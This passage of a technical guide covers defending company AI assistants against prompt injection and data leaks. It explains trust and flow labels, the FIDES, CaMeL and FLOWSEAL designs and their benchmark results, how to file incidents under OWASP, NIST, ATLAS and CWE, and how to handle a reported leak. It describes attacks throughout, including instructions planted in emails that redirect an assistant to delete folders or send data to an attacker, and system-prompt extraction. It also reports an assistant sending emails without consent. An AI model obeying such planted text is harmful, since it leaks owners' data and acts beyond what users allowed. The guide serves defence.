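where $\mathrm{T} \sqcup \mathrm{T} = \mathrm{T}$ and any combination that includes U gives U. Only people who may read both items may read something made from them, and a single untrusted item makes the whole combination untrusted. A finer version records who could have written each item. There the sets unite, since anybody who could write to either source could have influenced the result.

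Suppose Omar, the head of human resources, asks the assistant to compare a recruiter's email with the salary file. His colleague Lena is also allowed to read the file.

| Item | Permitted readers | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Omar's request | Anyone | Trusted |
| Recruiter's email | Omar and the recruiter | Untrusted |
| Salary file | Omar and Lena | Trusted |
| All three together | Omar | Untrusted |

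The flow rule permits a message only if every recipient is a permitted reader of what it contains. If $R$ is the set of recipients and $S$ is the set of permitted readers, the condition is $R \subseteq S$. The recruiter isn't a permitted reader of the salary file, so the assistant can't send it to him. The rule also blocks the file when there is no attacker and no email in the context, for example if Omar asks the assistant to send the recruiter a job description and the assistant attaches the salary file by mistake.

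The trust rule permits an action with consequences, such as deleting a folder, only if the context is trusted. If the recruiter's email contains an order to delete last year's applications, the software blocks the deletion because an untrusted item is in the context. The deletion involves no secret, so the rule would block it even if the salary file were absent.

| In the context with Omar's request | Proposed call | Flow rule | Trust rule |
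|---|---|---|---|
| Salary file | Send the file to the recruiter | Blocks | Allows |
| Recruiter's email | Delete a folder | Does not apply | Blocks |
| Recruiter's email | Send the recruiter a reply based on it | Allows | Blocks |
| Both | Send Lena a summary of both | Blocks | Blocks |

The developer has to decide whether a call that sends data must pass both rules or only one. Kolluri and colleagues, who use the same policies as Costa and colleagues, require only one. They reason that if the context is trusted, a message that breaks the flow rule probably reflects what the user wants. Many ordinary tasks depend on this leniency. If Priya asks the assistant to forward a customer's email to her manager, the flow rule alone would block the email because the manager isn't one of its original readers.

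The same leniency also allows accidental disclosure. When the assistant attaches the salary file by mistake, the context is trusted, so the call passes the trust rule and the file goes out. To prevent this, the company has to apply the flow rule to every message and require approval for any exception.

The company also has to apply the flow rule to the answer box, as a channel with one reader, Priya. Costa and colleagues treat a reply to the user as harmless and check only tool calls, although they note that a developer can place the check earlier. Their default design would not have stopped the assistant from showing Priya three salaries.

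### FIDES

The calculation has an awkward consequence. As soon as the assistant reads one outside email, its context is untrusted and it can take no further action with consequences. FIDES, the agent design that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids some of this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. If Priya asks for a summary of her three latest emails to go to her manager, FIDES proceeds like this:

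1. The planning model calls the email tool. The software stores the untrusted text in variables and shows the planning model only their names.
2. The planning model asks a second, quarantined model to summarize the contents of the variables. The quarantined model has no tools, and its summary goes into another variable.
3. The planning model calls the sending tool with the name of that variable, and the software inserts the summary.

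The planning model has not read the emails, so its context is still trusted and the message can be sent. An instruction in one of the emails can't make the planning model call another tool, but it can still spoil the summary, for instance by making the quarantined model return an empty one.

This doesn't work when the next step depends on what the emails contain, as when Priya asks the assistant to create a calendar entry if anyone has requested a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering "yes" or "no", which the planning model then reads. A choice among $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. The attacker can make the answer wrong but can't use it to spell out a new instruction. The developer may decide that one bit from an untrusted source is an acceptable risk. But the details of the meeting still come from the email,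 so a stranger can choose the time and the guests.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, leaving out the restricted answers. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 20 against an agent with the tool filter. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its policy checks off and none with them on. Hiding text greatly reduced the number of successful attacks, but without the checks the planning model could still open a variable and follow instructions in it.

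The next table gives the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

| AgentDojo suite | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The average task completion rate across the four suites fell from 84% without checks to 50% with FIDES. An ordinary agent with the checks added completed 42%, so hiding text in variables recovered part of the loss. The travel suite was an exception because the rules already permitted most of its tools in an untrusted context, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

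A better model can't recover everything, because in about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the agent has to look at data before it knows what to do next. Some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill, but the trust rule exists to stop the agent from following such instructions.

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, presents CaMeL, which also separates a planning model from a quarantined one. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains how CaMeL fixes a flaw in his earlier design, the Dual LLM pattern.

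Suppose Priya asks the assistant to find the buyer's address in the latest Northgate email and remind him about tomorrow's call. In the Dual LLM pattern, the planning model never sees the email, so an attacker can't change the plan. But the quarantined model has to extract the address, and an instruction in the email can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the original plan but sends the reminder to the attacker. If the task were to send a document, the attacker would receive it.

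In CaMeL, the planning model writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. The address's tag shows that it came from an outside email. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a policy receives each tool call before it runs, along with its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". The company's policy might allow messages to known contacts and ask Priya about any other address.

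*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with a sandbox, which limits what a program can connect to. If the sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the program send secrets in a plausible message, because the sandbox doesn't check where the message's contents came from.

The planning model in CaMeL can't revise its program after seeing the results of a tool call, whereas the one in FIDES can open a variable and accept tighter restrictions. That makes CaMeL strict, and in independent tests it failed to complete most ordinary tasks. In *Kairos*, with the same agent model, CaMeL cut the attack success rate to 0.4%, but ordinary task completion fell from 87.0% to 40.4%. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's published code and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded. CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, and SecureClaw's own system completed 59.

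Both papers present rival systems, so their teams had little reason to tune CaMeL, and another team might get better results with it. But the direction of the result is fairly secure. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, also found that adding it to individual agents had a substantial downside. Extending the protection across the group usually made this only slightly worse.

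Some of this loss may be avoidable. With that agent model, *Kairos* reports that its own system completed 84.6% of tasks and that 1.3% of attacks on it succeeded. For Progent, which enforces policies on tool calls, the figures were 82.1% and 5.4%. Neither system stopped every attack, and both were tested only against a fixed set.

### FLOWSEAL

FIDES and CaMeL mainly address strangers who plant instructions. FLOWSEAL, which Shim and colleagues presented in September 2026, addresses people who use ordinary requests to get secrets out of an agent. Besides the deletion trick, Shim and colleagues tried asking an agent to fill in its part of a shared page, and sending an innocent email whose real request was on a separate page.

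The system starts with a register of sensitive records and their owners. Whenever the agent reads one of these records, the software logs the read. Whenever the agent tries to write or share something, the software intercepts the call and checks the destination. If the destination is neither trusted nor banned, a separate language model compares the proposed text with the protected records and labels the text "safe" or "blocked". This checker doesn't receive the conversation, so a story that misled the agent can't reach it by that route.

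| Attack | Leaked with a detailed privacy prompt | Leaked with FLOWSEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Deleting false entries | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Splitting the request between channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

Agents with FLOWSEAL completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for agents with the best prompt-based defense. Those tasks never required the agent to share anything sensitive. When Shim and colleagues changed the setup so that the owner would consent if asked, agents with FLOWSEAL delivered only 32.7% of the records they should have shared, mostly because they asked for consent less often. With four other defenses, agents delivered 61% to 86%. For a company whose assistant regularly has to pass on private information, this shortfall would matter far more than the 3.5-point drop on ordinary tasks.

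The results also depend heavily on the checker. Under the shared-page attack, 24.9% of protected facts leaked when the checker approved everything, and the agent completed no ordinary tasks when the checker blocked everything. The formal guarantee therefore holds only when a language model makes no mistakes, and Shim and colleagues say its main weakness is paraphrase. They exclude prompt injection from their threat model, so FLOWSEAL complements the trust rule but does not replace it.

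Shim and colleagues also state that FIDES relies on the language model to enforce its policies. That doesn't match the published algorithm, in which ordinary code checks each tool call and stops the run if the call breaks a policy.

### Wrong labels and narrow labels

Every guarantee above depends on correct labels. If somebody marks the salary file as readable by all staff, the flow rule will let the assistant send it to all staff. If the developer marks calendar invitations as trusted because they come from the company's own calendar, the trust rule will let the assistant follow instructions from any stranger who can send an invitation.

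Unusually good labels contributed to the zero in the FIDES results. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. That gives a clear baseline for comparing designs, but a company doesn't know in advance where its attackers will write. It has to mark everything an outsider could influence as untrusted, so its system will complete fewer tasks.

Labels can also be correct and still too narrow. In the example above, Lena may read the salary file, but she can't receive Omar's summary because the recruiter didn't write to her. The effect grows with the number of sources. If a colleague may read each of ten documents with probability 0.9, and the permissions are independent, the chance that she may read a summary of all ten is

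$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

The summary might draw on only two of them. Costa and colleagues mention a remedy by Siddiqui and colleagues, which identifies the documents that influenced the answer and regenerates it from those alone, so the new answer carries only their labels. This requires a second run, and the new answer can be as useful as the first only if the software identifies the right documents.

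### Approving exceptions

When a rule blocks something legitimate, a person has to decide. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests made information-flow control look worse than it is, because they compared it with agents that act without asking anyone. In practice, companies often make people approve every action with consequences. A fairer measure is how many tasks an agent finishes with a given number of interruptions:

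$$\mathrm{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ approvals}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

One study tested four agents on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini. The ordinary agent had to ask permission before every action with consequences, while the others had to ask only when an action would break a rule. Prudentia, the study's own design, builds on FIDES. Its planning model knows the rules and can take them into account when planning.

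| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

The ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals over all the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19. If the company's work resembled AgentDojo's 97 tasks, an employee who made four requests a day would see about two approval prompts a day with the ordinary agent and fewer than one with FIDES.

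Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each action. If Priya's colleague emails her a list of ten jobs, she can endorse the email once and the assistant will do all ten, instead of asking her ten times. But she might skim the email and miss an eleventh item that a stranger added to a quoted reply. Her endorsement makes the entire text trusted, so the trust rule no longer applies to any of it.

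No attacks succeeded in these tests, but Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would notice and refuse every malicious action. People tire of approval requests and begin to accept them without reading. Willison cites Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

A company can measure this weakness by recording how often and how quickly staff approve prompts. If they approve nearly every one within a second or two, the approvals provide little protection. The company can also send occasional dummy requests that staff should refuse and count how many they approve. Each approval prompt should use the software's own labels to show where the text came from and who would receive it, because an attacker may have influenced any description the assistant writes.

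### Information in choices and ordinary answers

The formal guarantee in FIDES covers content that the agent copies or derives, but not information in the agent's choice of action. Suppose the assistant reads a confidential budget and then sends Northgate one of two standard notices, depending on a figure in the budget. Both notices are public, so the flow rule permits either, yet Northgate can infer something about the figure from the notice it receives. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding nearly every visible action after the agent had read anything confidential. Their model also excludes timing and network packet sizes.

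Ordinary answers can also reveal information about a secret. Fairoze and colleagues' decoders recovered a hidden number from lists that never contained it. An output filter would have nothing to block in such a list, and FLOWSEAL's checker would probably classify it as safe.

Strict labelling does cover these traces, because under the calculation above, everything the model writes inherits the labels of everything in its context, whether or not the text appears to use it. If the context contains a door code that only the security team may read, only the security team may read the list of numbers. Nobody else can recover the code by decoding the list, because they never receive it.

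That restriction is too severe for most assistants. If the door code is in the system prompt, only the security team can read the assistant's answers, even one about delivery dates. If a developer relaxes the label for answers that look harmless, protected content can again leak by the route the decoders used. It is usually better to take the code out of the context and have ordinary software check it when somebody types it in.

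## Filing failures under the security standards

When a control fails, somebody usually has to file the failure under a published scheme. Auditors and customers ask for the category, and a standard label helps a security team find how others fixed the same fault. But the main schemes classify different things, so one incident can have several labels in one scheme and none in another. OWASP ranks risks, while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has one document that classifies attacks and another that lists risks. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of flaws in software and hardware.

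### OWASP's lists since 2023

OWASP (2026) released the third edition of its *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* on 3 August. Prompt Injection has ranked first in every edition. Sensitive Information Disclosure rose from sixth in 2023 to second in the next edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*. The table gives the ranks of the five categories most relevant here.

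| Category, under its 2026 name | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive Agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Hidden Context Exposure | Not listed | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | 8 |
| Improper Output Handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |

OWASP numbers its categories by rank, so the same number can refer to different categories in different years. "LLM06" was disclosure in 2023, Excessive Agency in 2025 and Unbounded Consumption (runaway use of computing resources) in 2026. An incident record should therefore include the year, as in "LLM06:2025".

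OWASP's list mixes causes, such as Prompt Injection, with outcomes, such as Sensitive Information Disclosure. Only one of the three scenarios in *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* involves an attacker, who gets past input filters. In another, a user receives somebody else's personal data because of poor sanitization, and in the third, a developer carelessly includes sensitive data in training. The entry also warns that prompt injection can bypass restrictions in a system prompt, which makes it one cause of disclosure.

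Excessive Agency means that a system has more tools, permissions or autonomy than its work requires, which makes other failures worse. Improper Output Handling concerns what other software does with the model's output. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by the security-testing vendor Invicti, this category now explicitly covers programs that automatically fetch outside resources mentioned in an answer. EchoLeak took data out of Copilot this way, so it fits the first, second and tenth categories. This overlap is harmless in a checklist but matters when counting incidents.

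OWASP has had a separate list for agents since December 2025. Invicti explains that the older list treats the model as a component inside an application, while the newer one treats it as an actor with tools and memory. Both lists apply to the company assistant because it can send messages.

### Why hidden context should not be considered secret

Hidden Context Exposure replaced System Prompt Leakage and widened the category from the system prompt alone to all hidden context, including tool descriptions and retrieved policy text. The 2026 document, as Invicti quotes it, tells developers to "design under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable".

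Hidden context stays secret only if the model refuses to reveal it, and attackers have overcome such refusals since the first prompt-leaking experiments. But the advice not to rely on this secrecy would be sound even if extraction were difficult. SecureFlag, a security-training company, says the danger usually comes from a developer putting a password in the prompt, or relying on the model to enforce a rule that ordinary software should enforce, rather than from the prompt's wording.

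OWASP treats exposure mainly as an amplifier of other risks. An attacker who knows the assistant's rules can write a more precise injection, and one who has seen the tool descriptions knows which tools to target. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026), a post for the internet company Akamai, recommends watching for attempts to learn these details, since attackers increasingly map a system before they exploit it. OWASP's severity scale for the category runs from informational to critical, depending on what an attacker could do next.

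Suppose the developer instructs the company assistant, in its system prompt, to offer new customers a 5% discount but accept up to 12%. A buyer who extracts the prompt will ask for 12%. If ordinary software enforces the limit, he can't get more, but the company has lost its bargaining position. The developer can move the 12% limit into the software that checks offers, which returns only "accept" or "refuse". The buyer could still find the limit by making repeated offers, so the software should also cap the number of offers.

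OWASP's advice is about design and isn't a test for whether a disclosure has occurred. A salary in the hidden context is still protected content. But if a developer writes a system prompt that the company would be willing to publish, and the company then drops the rule that keeps it confidential, an employee who obtains the prompt hasn't caused a disclosure.

### Votes and incidents

OWASP based its first two lists on practitioners' judgment alone. For 2026, it checked their vote against incident records. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company that drew on the OWASP document and interviews, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers to sort the incidents, of which 6,639, or 86%, had enough detail to classify.

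The vote carries three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. The project leaders reasoned that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data should not override the votes of hundreds of practitioners. The incidents can still move an entry by a tier when the two sources differ widely.

The most useful difference between the vote and the incident data concerned prompt injection, which came first in the vote but would have fallen outside the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incidents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the two sources corresponded closely on disclosure, and Invicti calls it the one entry on which they fully agree. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says they agreed most clearly on Excessive Agency. These two statements don't conflict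 if Invicti and Bargury mean different things by "agree".

The final order can't be a weighted average of positions. Injection was first in the vote and at best eleventh by incidents, which would give it an average of at least

$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 11 = 3.5$$

If both the vote and the data ranked disclosure second, its average rank would be 2, which would put it at the top of the list. OWASP presumably combined scores instead, so that a large lead in the vote could outweigh a low score in the data, or adjusted the result by judgment. Either way, injection's first place mostly reflects what practitioners worry about. They had also seen injection at the top of both earlier lists, which may have influenced their votes.

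### Why there are so few recorded injections

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". Teams work hard against injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database and the count understates the risk. Invicti goes further and concludes that low counts "mean the defenses are working". But other things can produce a low count. If attackers make $A$ attempts, the number of records filed as injection is

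$$N = A \times s \times d \times p \times f$$

where $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed, $d$ the share of successes that somebody notices, $p$ the share of those that become public, and $f$ the share of public cases that a database files as injection. The defense effect is a low $s$. Two invented situations produce the same count.

| | Good defenses | Poor detection and filing |
|---|---|---|
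| Attempts | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Successful | 1% | 10% |
| Noticed | 50% | 10% |
| Made public | 20% | 20% |
| Filed as injection | 100% | 50% |
| **Records** | **100** | **100** |
| **Successful attacks** | **1,000** | **10,000** |

Some evidence supports the defense effect. Researchers found EchoLeak and the other product flaws described earlier, and the vendors fixed them with no known victims. But adaptive attackers have defeated many published defenses in tests. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, better detection by models can't be the main reason for the low count. Access limits might still be stopping attacks that fool the model, or few criminals may have tried.

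Under-reporting is plausible, since most of these attacks gave the user a normal answer and some might have left no trace in the customer's own logs. Even a company that discovers a leak and has to notify the people affected may know which data got out but not how.

The choice of databases also affects the rankings. A vulnerability database has one entry for each flaw in a product, however many people it affects, and usually has no entry for an injection into an assistant that a company built for itself. Microsoft gives public numbers to critical flaws in its cloud services, as it did for EchoLeak. But it announced the fault involving labelled emails in a service advisory to customers, which does not by itself create an entry in a vulnerability database. This bias can't fully explain the rankings, because many accidental disclosures are also service faults, and disclosure still ranked high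 on incidents. Misinformation seldom involves a software flaw, so its high position is probably due in large part to the database of harms.

Filing by outcome instead of cause can change the totals for the same set of incidents. Suppose that of 100 incidents, 40 are injections that disclosed data, 20 are injections that did something else, and 40 are accidental disclosures. If each incident gets only one category, filing the 40 mixed cases by outcome gives 20 injections and 80 disclosures, while filing them by cause gives 60 injections and 40 disclosures.

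*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset that may not resemble OWASP's, shows how this can happen. Its attack vector field takes one value, so EchoLeak, which was both "prompt-injection" and "data-exfiltration", can be filed under only one of them. A separate field can hold several OWASP categories, so two people counting injections could get different totals if they used different fields. The dataset also has an entry for every probe in a well-known program for scanning language models, and a probe is a test that may never have harmed anyone.

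Injection could have ranked low and disclosure high because incidents were filed by outcome, or because most disclosures really are accidents, as Infosecurity Magazine's account of the entry suggests. To decide between these explanations, two people could read the original reports for a random sample of 300 records filed under disclosure or Excessive Agency and look for signs of injection. If they found it in 60, the true share would probably be between 16% and 25%, and OWASP could correct its count. The sample would provide little information about attacks that never became public. It could also miss injections among the 1,075 incidents that OWASP's classifiers set aside, since reports that don't explain how data escaped are hard to classify by cause.

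For now, the low count is weak evidence about how often injection succeeds. The rank is also a poor guide to what a particular company should fix first. A company whose assistant reads no outside text faces little risk from strangers' instructions, but its folder permissions may still be badly set.

### NIST, MITRE and CWE

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), classifies attacks on generative models partly by the attacker's objective, which may be to disrupt the system's availability, violate its integrity, compromise privacy, or enable misuse. It also distinguishes attacks by means, with direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection as separate classes. Separating means from objectives is an improvement on a single list, but the objective can differ from the outcome. When a filter stops the message to Northgate, nothing leaks, although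 the attacker's objective was to compromise privacy.

The second NIST document, the *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1) of 2024, lists twelve risks for organizations to manage. It discusses prompt injection under Information Security. Data Privacy covers leakage and unauthorized use of personal or sensitive data, and doesn't require an attacker. Because it covers unauthorized use as well as leakage, it can include a case like the Copilot fault, in which no additional person read the protected content.

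ATLAS classifies what adversaries do by tactic (the attacker's purpose, such as exfiltration) and technique (the method). *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, an unofficial guide, likens it to ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on company networks. The guide maps OWASP's Prompt Injection to the ATLAS technique AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection. That mapping works for the Northgate email but not for the shared template whose stray note made the assistant copy in every contact. OWASP's definition includes such accidents, but ATLAS doesn't cover them because they involve no adversary. Anyone filing an incident should therefore check each scheme's definition, even when a published mapping links the categories.

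CWE describes flaws that exist whether or not anyone exploits them. CWE-1427, Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting, applies when a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish that data from the developer's instructions. CWE-200, Exposure of Sensitive Information to an Unauthorized Actor, applies when a product reveals information to someone without permission to have it, who can be an innocent user. CWE's guidance discourages filing vulnerabilities under CWE-200 because people often use it to record a loss of confidentiality rather than the mistake that caused it.

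### Three cases under every scheme

The table files EchoLeak, the Copilot fault with labelled emails, and an employee who obtains a confidential system prompt just by asking for it.

| Scheme | Requires an attacker? | EchoLeak | Copilot's labelled emails | System prompt on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, 2026 | No | LLM01 for the cause, LLM02 for the outcome, LLM10 for the channel | LLM02 | LLM08, plus LLM02 if the prompt contains credentials |
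| NIST AI 100-2 | Yes | Indirect prompt injection to compromise privacy | No category | Direct prompting attack to extract information, if the employee counts as an attacker |
| NIST AI 600-1 | No | Information Security and Data Privacy | Data Privacy | No close fit, but Intellectual Property if the prompt is a trade secret |
| MITRE ATLAS | Yes | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051), then LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) | No category | System prompt extraction (AML.T0056), if the employee counts as an adversary |
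| CWE | No | CWE-1427, with CWE-200 describing the result | Depends on the faulty code | CWE-200, or CWE-1427 if the employee overrode a ban |

EchoLeak is the easiest failure to file because it has an attacker, a technique and a leak. Its public record, CVE-2025-32711, describes an AI command injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot that lets an unauthorized attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10. The record gives the cause and the outcome but not the channel, so an engineer searching vulnerability records for leaks through automatically loaded images could easily miss the best-known example.

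The Copilot fault does not fit either scheme that requires an attacker. A company that organizes its incident log around ATLAS would have to leave it out or misdescribe it as an attack. The fault is also hard to classify under CWE. By Microsoft's account nobody new read the emails, so CWE-200 fits only if Copilot itself counts as the unauthorized actor. The phrase "code issue" is too vague to identify a better entry.

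The category for the employee's request depends on facts that the schemes leave to the judgment of whoever files it. A curious employee is hardly an adversary, but a competitor who typed the same words into a public chatbot would be. The category also depends on the company's rules about the prompt, so two careful people could agree about everything that happened and still classify it differently.

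### Recording cause, outcome and channel

A company can avoid most of these difficulties by recording each failure in fields it defines itself and adding the standards' labels afterwards. At a minimum, it needs separate fields for the cause, the outcome and the channel.

| Incident | Cause | Outcome | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | The model followed instructions in an outside email | Researchers extracted internal data, with no known victims | Image address, requested automatically |
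| Copilot's labelled emails | Code failed to apply a DLP rule | Copilot used emails that their label put off limits | Answer to the user |
| System prompt on request | The model recited confidential text in its context | An employee read the instructions | Answer to the user |
| Northgate email, stopped by a filter | The model followed instructions in an outside email | None, because the filter blocked the message | Message to Northgate, attempted |

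Each field should accept more than one value, since an incident can have two causes. The cause field also needs separate entries for "no injection found" and "not investigated", since a blank could mean either and somebody will later count it as "no injection found".

The labels then follow from the fields. If the cause is an injection by an outsider, the record gets LLM01:2026, AML.T0051 and CWE-1427. If protected content reached the wrong reader, it gets LLM02:2026 whatever the cause. Invicti reports that an appendix to OWASP's document links the ten categories to nine other frameworks and gives the version of each. ATLAS, CWE and AI 600-1 are among the nine, but AI 100-2 is not, so a company that uses AI 100-2 has to link it to the categories itself. When OWASP next renumbers its list, the company can change the rules that produce the labels without rereading every old incident.

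Attempts that caused no harm belong in the same log. Suppose a company detects 400 injections that reached its assistant in one quarter, two of which disclosed something. In the next quarter, it detects 40, and two again disclose something. The number of disclosures hasn't changed, but their share of detected injections has risen from 0.5% to 5%. Either the defenses have become weaker, the attackers have become better, or the company is missing attempts it used to detect.

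## Handling a report or an incident

The first sign of a failure is often only a screenshot. Suppose Priya sends the company's security team a picture of an answer with the message "the assistant just showed me other people's pay". Nobody yet knows whether the figures are real, whether anyone attacked the assistant, or who else has seen such answers. The team works through eight steps:

1. Preserve the full context window and the tool records.
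2. Confirm that the content is real.
3. Stop further disclosure.
4. Find the cause.
5. Count the people affected.
6. Fix the fault.
7. Retest.
8. Notify regulators, customers and the people affected, where a law or contract requires it.

The order of these steps can change. If the assistant is still sending files to a stranger, the team should stop it before checking whether the files are genuine. The legal deadline for notification may also fall before the retest. But the team should preserve the records first whenever possible, because an accurate replay becomes much harder once somebody deletes an email, corrects the permissions or updates the model.

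The team should save the conversation, the hidden context, the arguments and results of every tool call, and the permissions in effect at the time. It should also suspend automatic deletion. If the company keeps logs for 30 days and the report arrives 28 days after the incident, the team has two days to copy them.

The company can do none of this if it never recorded the data. TechInformed's *Microsoft publishes prompt abuse playbook for enterprise AI* reports that Microsoft's incident responders have published a playbook for investigating "prompt abuse", their term for inputs crafted to make an AI tool act outside its purpose. Such inputs may leave little or no obvious trace. Microsoft warns in Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* that attempts to reach sensitive information can go unnoticed without proper logging.

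Priya's screenshot is a new copy of the salaries, so the team should store it where few people can open it. They should also ask her not to forward it or question the assistant further, since each answer could disclose something else.

### Telling a leak from a fabrication

A language model can generate a plausible but false salary or medical record, so a convincing answer may not contain any protected data. An unedited screenshot shows what appeared on the screen but not where the text came from.

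Reports about Instinct, a personal assistant that reads and sends email, show how hard it can be to verify a disclosure. In August 2026, people testing it complained that it had sent emails without their consent, according to OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026). A further report in September relied on screenshots and the assistant's own admission, neither of which could establish whether the text was somebody's real data. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), the developer, Spear Street Technology, had said that it took early users' security concerns seriously and had made changes to prevent some actions. That reply concerned the August complaints and did not settle whether the screenshots showed real data.

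An assistant's admission is weak evidence because the model generates it in the same way as any other answer. Unless it can read the system's logs, it can't check where its earlier text came from. Let $L$ mean that the text was a leak, $F$ that it was a fabrication, and $A$ that the assistant admits to a leak when asked. Then

$$\frac{P(L \mid A)}{P(F \mid A)} = \frac{P(L)}{P(F)} \times \frac{P(A \mid L)}{P(A \mid F)}$$

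If the assistant admits to a leak 80% of the time whether its answer was leaked or invented, the last fraction is 1 and the admission doesn't change the probability that the leak was real. An investigator can estimate this fraction by asking the assistant the same accusing question after answers known to be invented and after planted leaks.

To find out whether the content is real, the investigator searches stored records for each name, number and date in the answer, allowing for changes of format such as "42k" for 42,000. The investigator then checks the logs to see whether the matching record was in the context window.

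| What the records show | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The text matches a record that was in the context | A leak |
| The text matches a record that was not in the context | A leak by another route, such as a cache, a public source for the same facts, or a lucky guess |
| Some details match and others do not | A mixture of real and invented details, or an outdated copy of the record |
| Nothing matches | A fabrication, a record since deleted, or data from outside the company |

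A single match can be a coincidence. Suppose each colleague's salary could be any of 50 round figures, all equally likely. An invented salary would be right one time in 50, but three invented salaries would all be right only one time in 125,000. Real salaries cluster around typical values, which makes lucky guesses more common, but three exact matches would still be strong evidence of a leak.

The company can't search the records of the provider's other customers, so only the provider can rule out a leak from one of them. In *URGENT* (2026), the security researcher Adam Uzonyi says that he was using ChatGPT normally when it showed him what looked like a stranger's medical information. He reported this to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, a platform that handles reports of security flaws for companies. A reviewer closed the report as "Not reproducible" and asked for proof of impact.

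After Uzonyi submitted further reports, a wider internal review confirmed an underlying fault that "occurred only in narrow conditions". The report received the highest priority rating, P1, and a $2,000 reward. Uzonyi writes in his abstract that OpenAI confirmed the data was real, but later writes that OpenAI did not confirm this. The later statement fits the message he reproduces, in which OpenAI wrote only that the output "appeared to contain" potentially sensitive information. The patient described in the output may therefore not have been real.

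Uzonyi recommends that somebody with access to the provider's logs check any such report before closing it. This is sound advice, since a failure to reproduce an answer doesn't show that the original was invented. Specific, consistent details are also a reason to check, as he argues, but they are poor evidence of a leak by themselves because models can invent specific details too. His report was titled "prompt injection" although he had injected nothing, so a team that assigned reports by title could have sent it to the wrong people.

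Some content, such as a résumé, is easier to verify because it usually names a person who can confirm it. The company that runs the model should contact that person itself, so that whoever reported the leak doesn't have to use a stranger's private details. In April 2026, OECD's *Kimi AI Model Leaks User Resume Data, Causing Privacy Breach in China* (2026) described how Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, showed a user someone else's résumé during a routine task. The AI-generated summary states that the data proved authentic but doesn't identify who checked it.

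### Stopping further disclosure

If the logs show signs of an injection, the team has to cut off the assistant's access to the untrusted source, the outbound channel and any poisoned memory. For the Northgate email, the team first removes every copy from the assistant's search, keeping one as evidence. It then turns off the tool that sent the price list, because a reworded email could arrive soon after.

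An injected instruction can make the assistant save a note to memory, and that note will return to the context window in future conversations, even after the email is gone. The team should therefore restore the assistant's memory from a copy made before the email arrived. If there is no such copy, the team should suspend every memory saved since the email arrived, because a poisoned note may look harmless to a reader.

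After a retrieval or delivery fault, the team should turn off the feature and check the permissions, indexes and caches behind it, because there is no hostile source to block and any ordinary question may trigger the fault again. According to Futurism, the accounting software company Sage took its assistant offline for several hours after the assistant showed a customer other businesses' data in reply to a request for recent invoices. Sage called the incident a "minor issue" that showed "unrelated business information" to very few customers, and denied that the assistant had leaked sensitive information.

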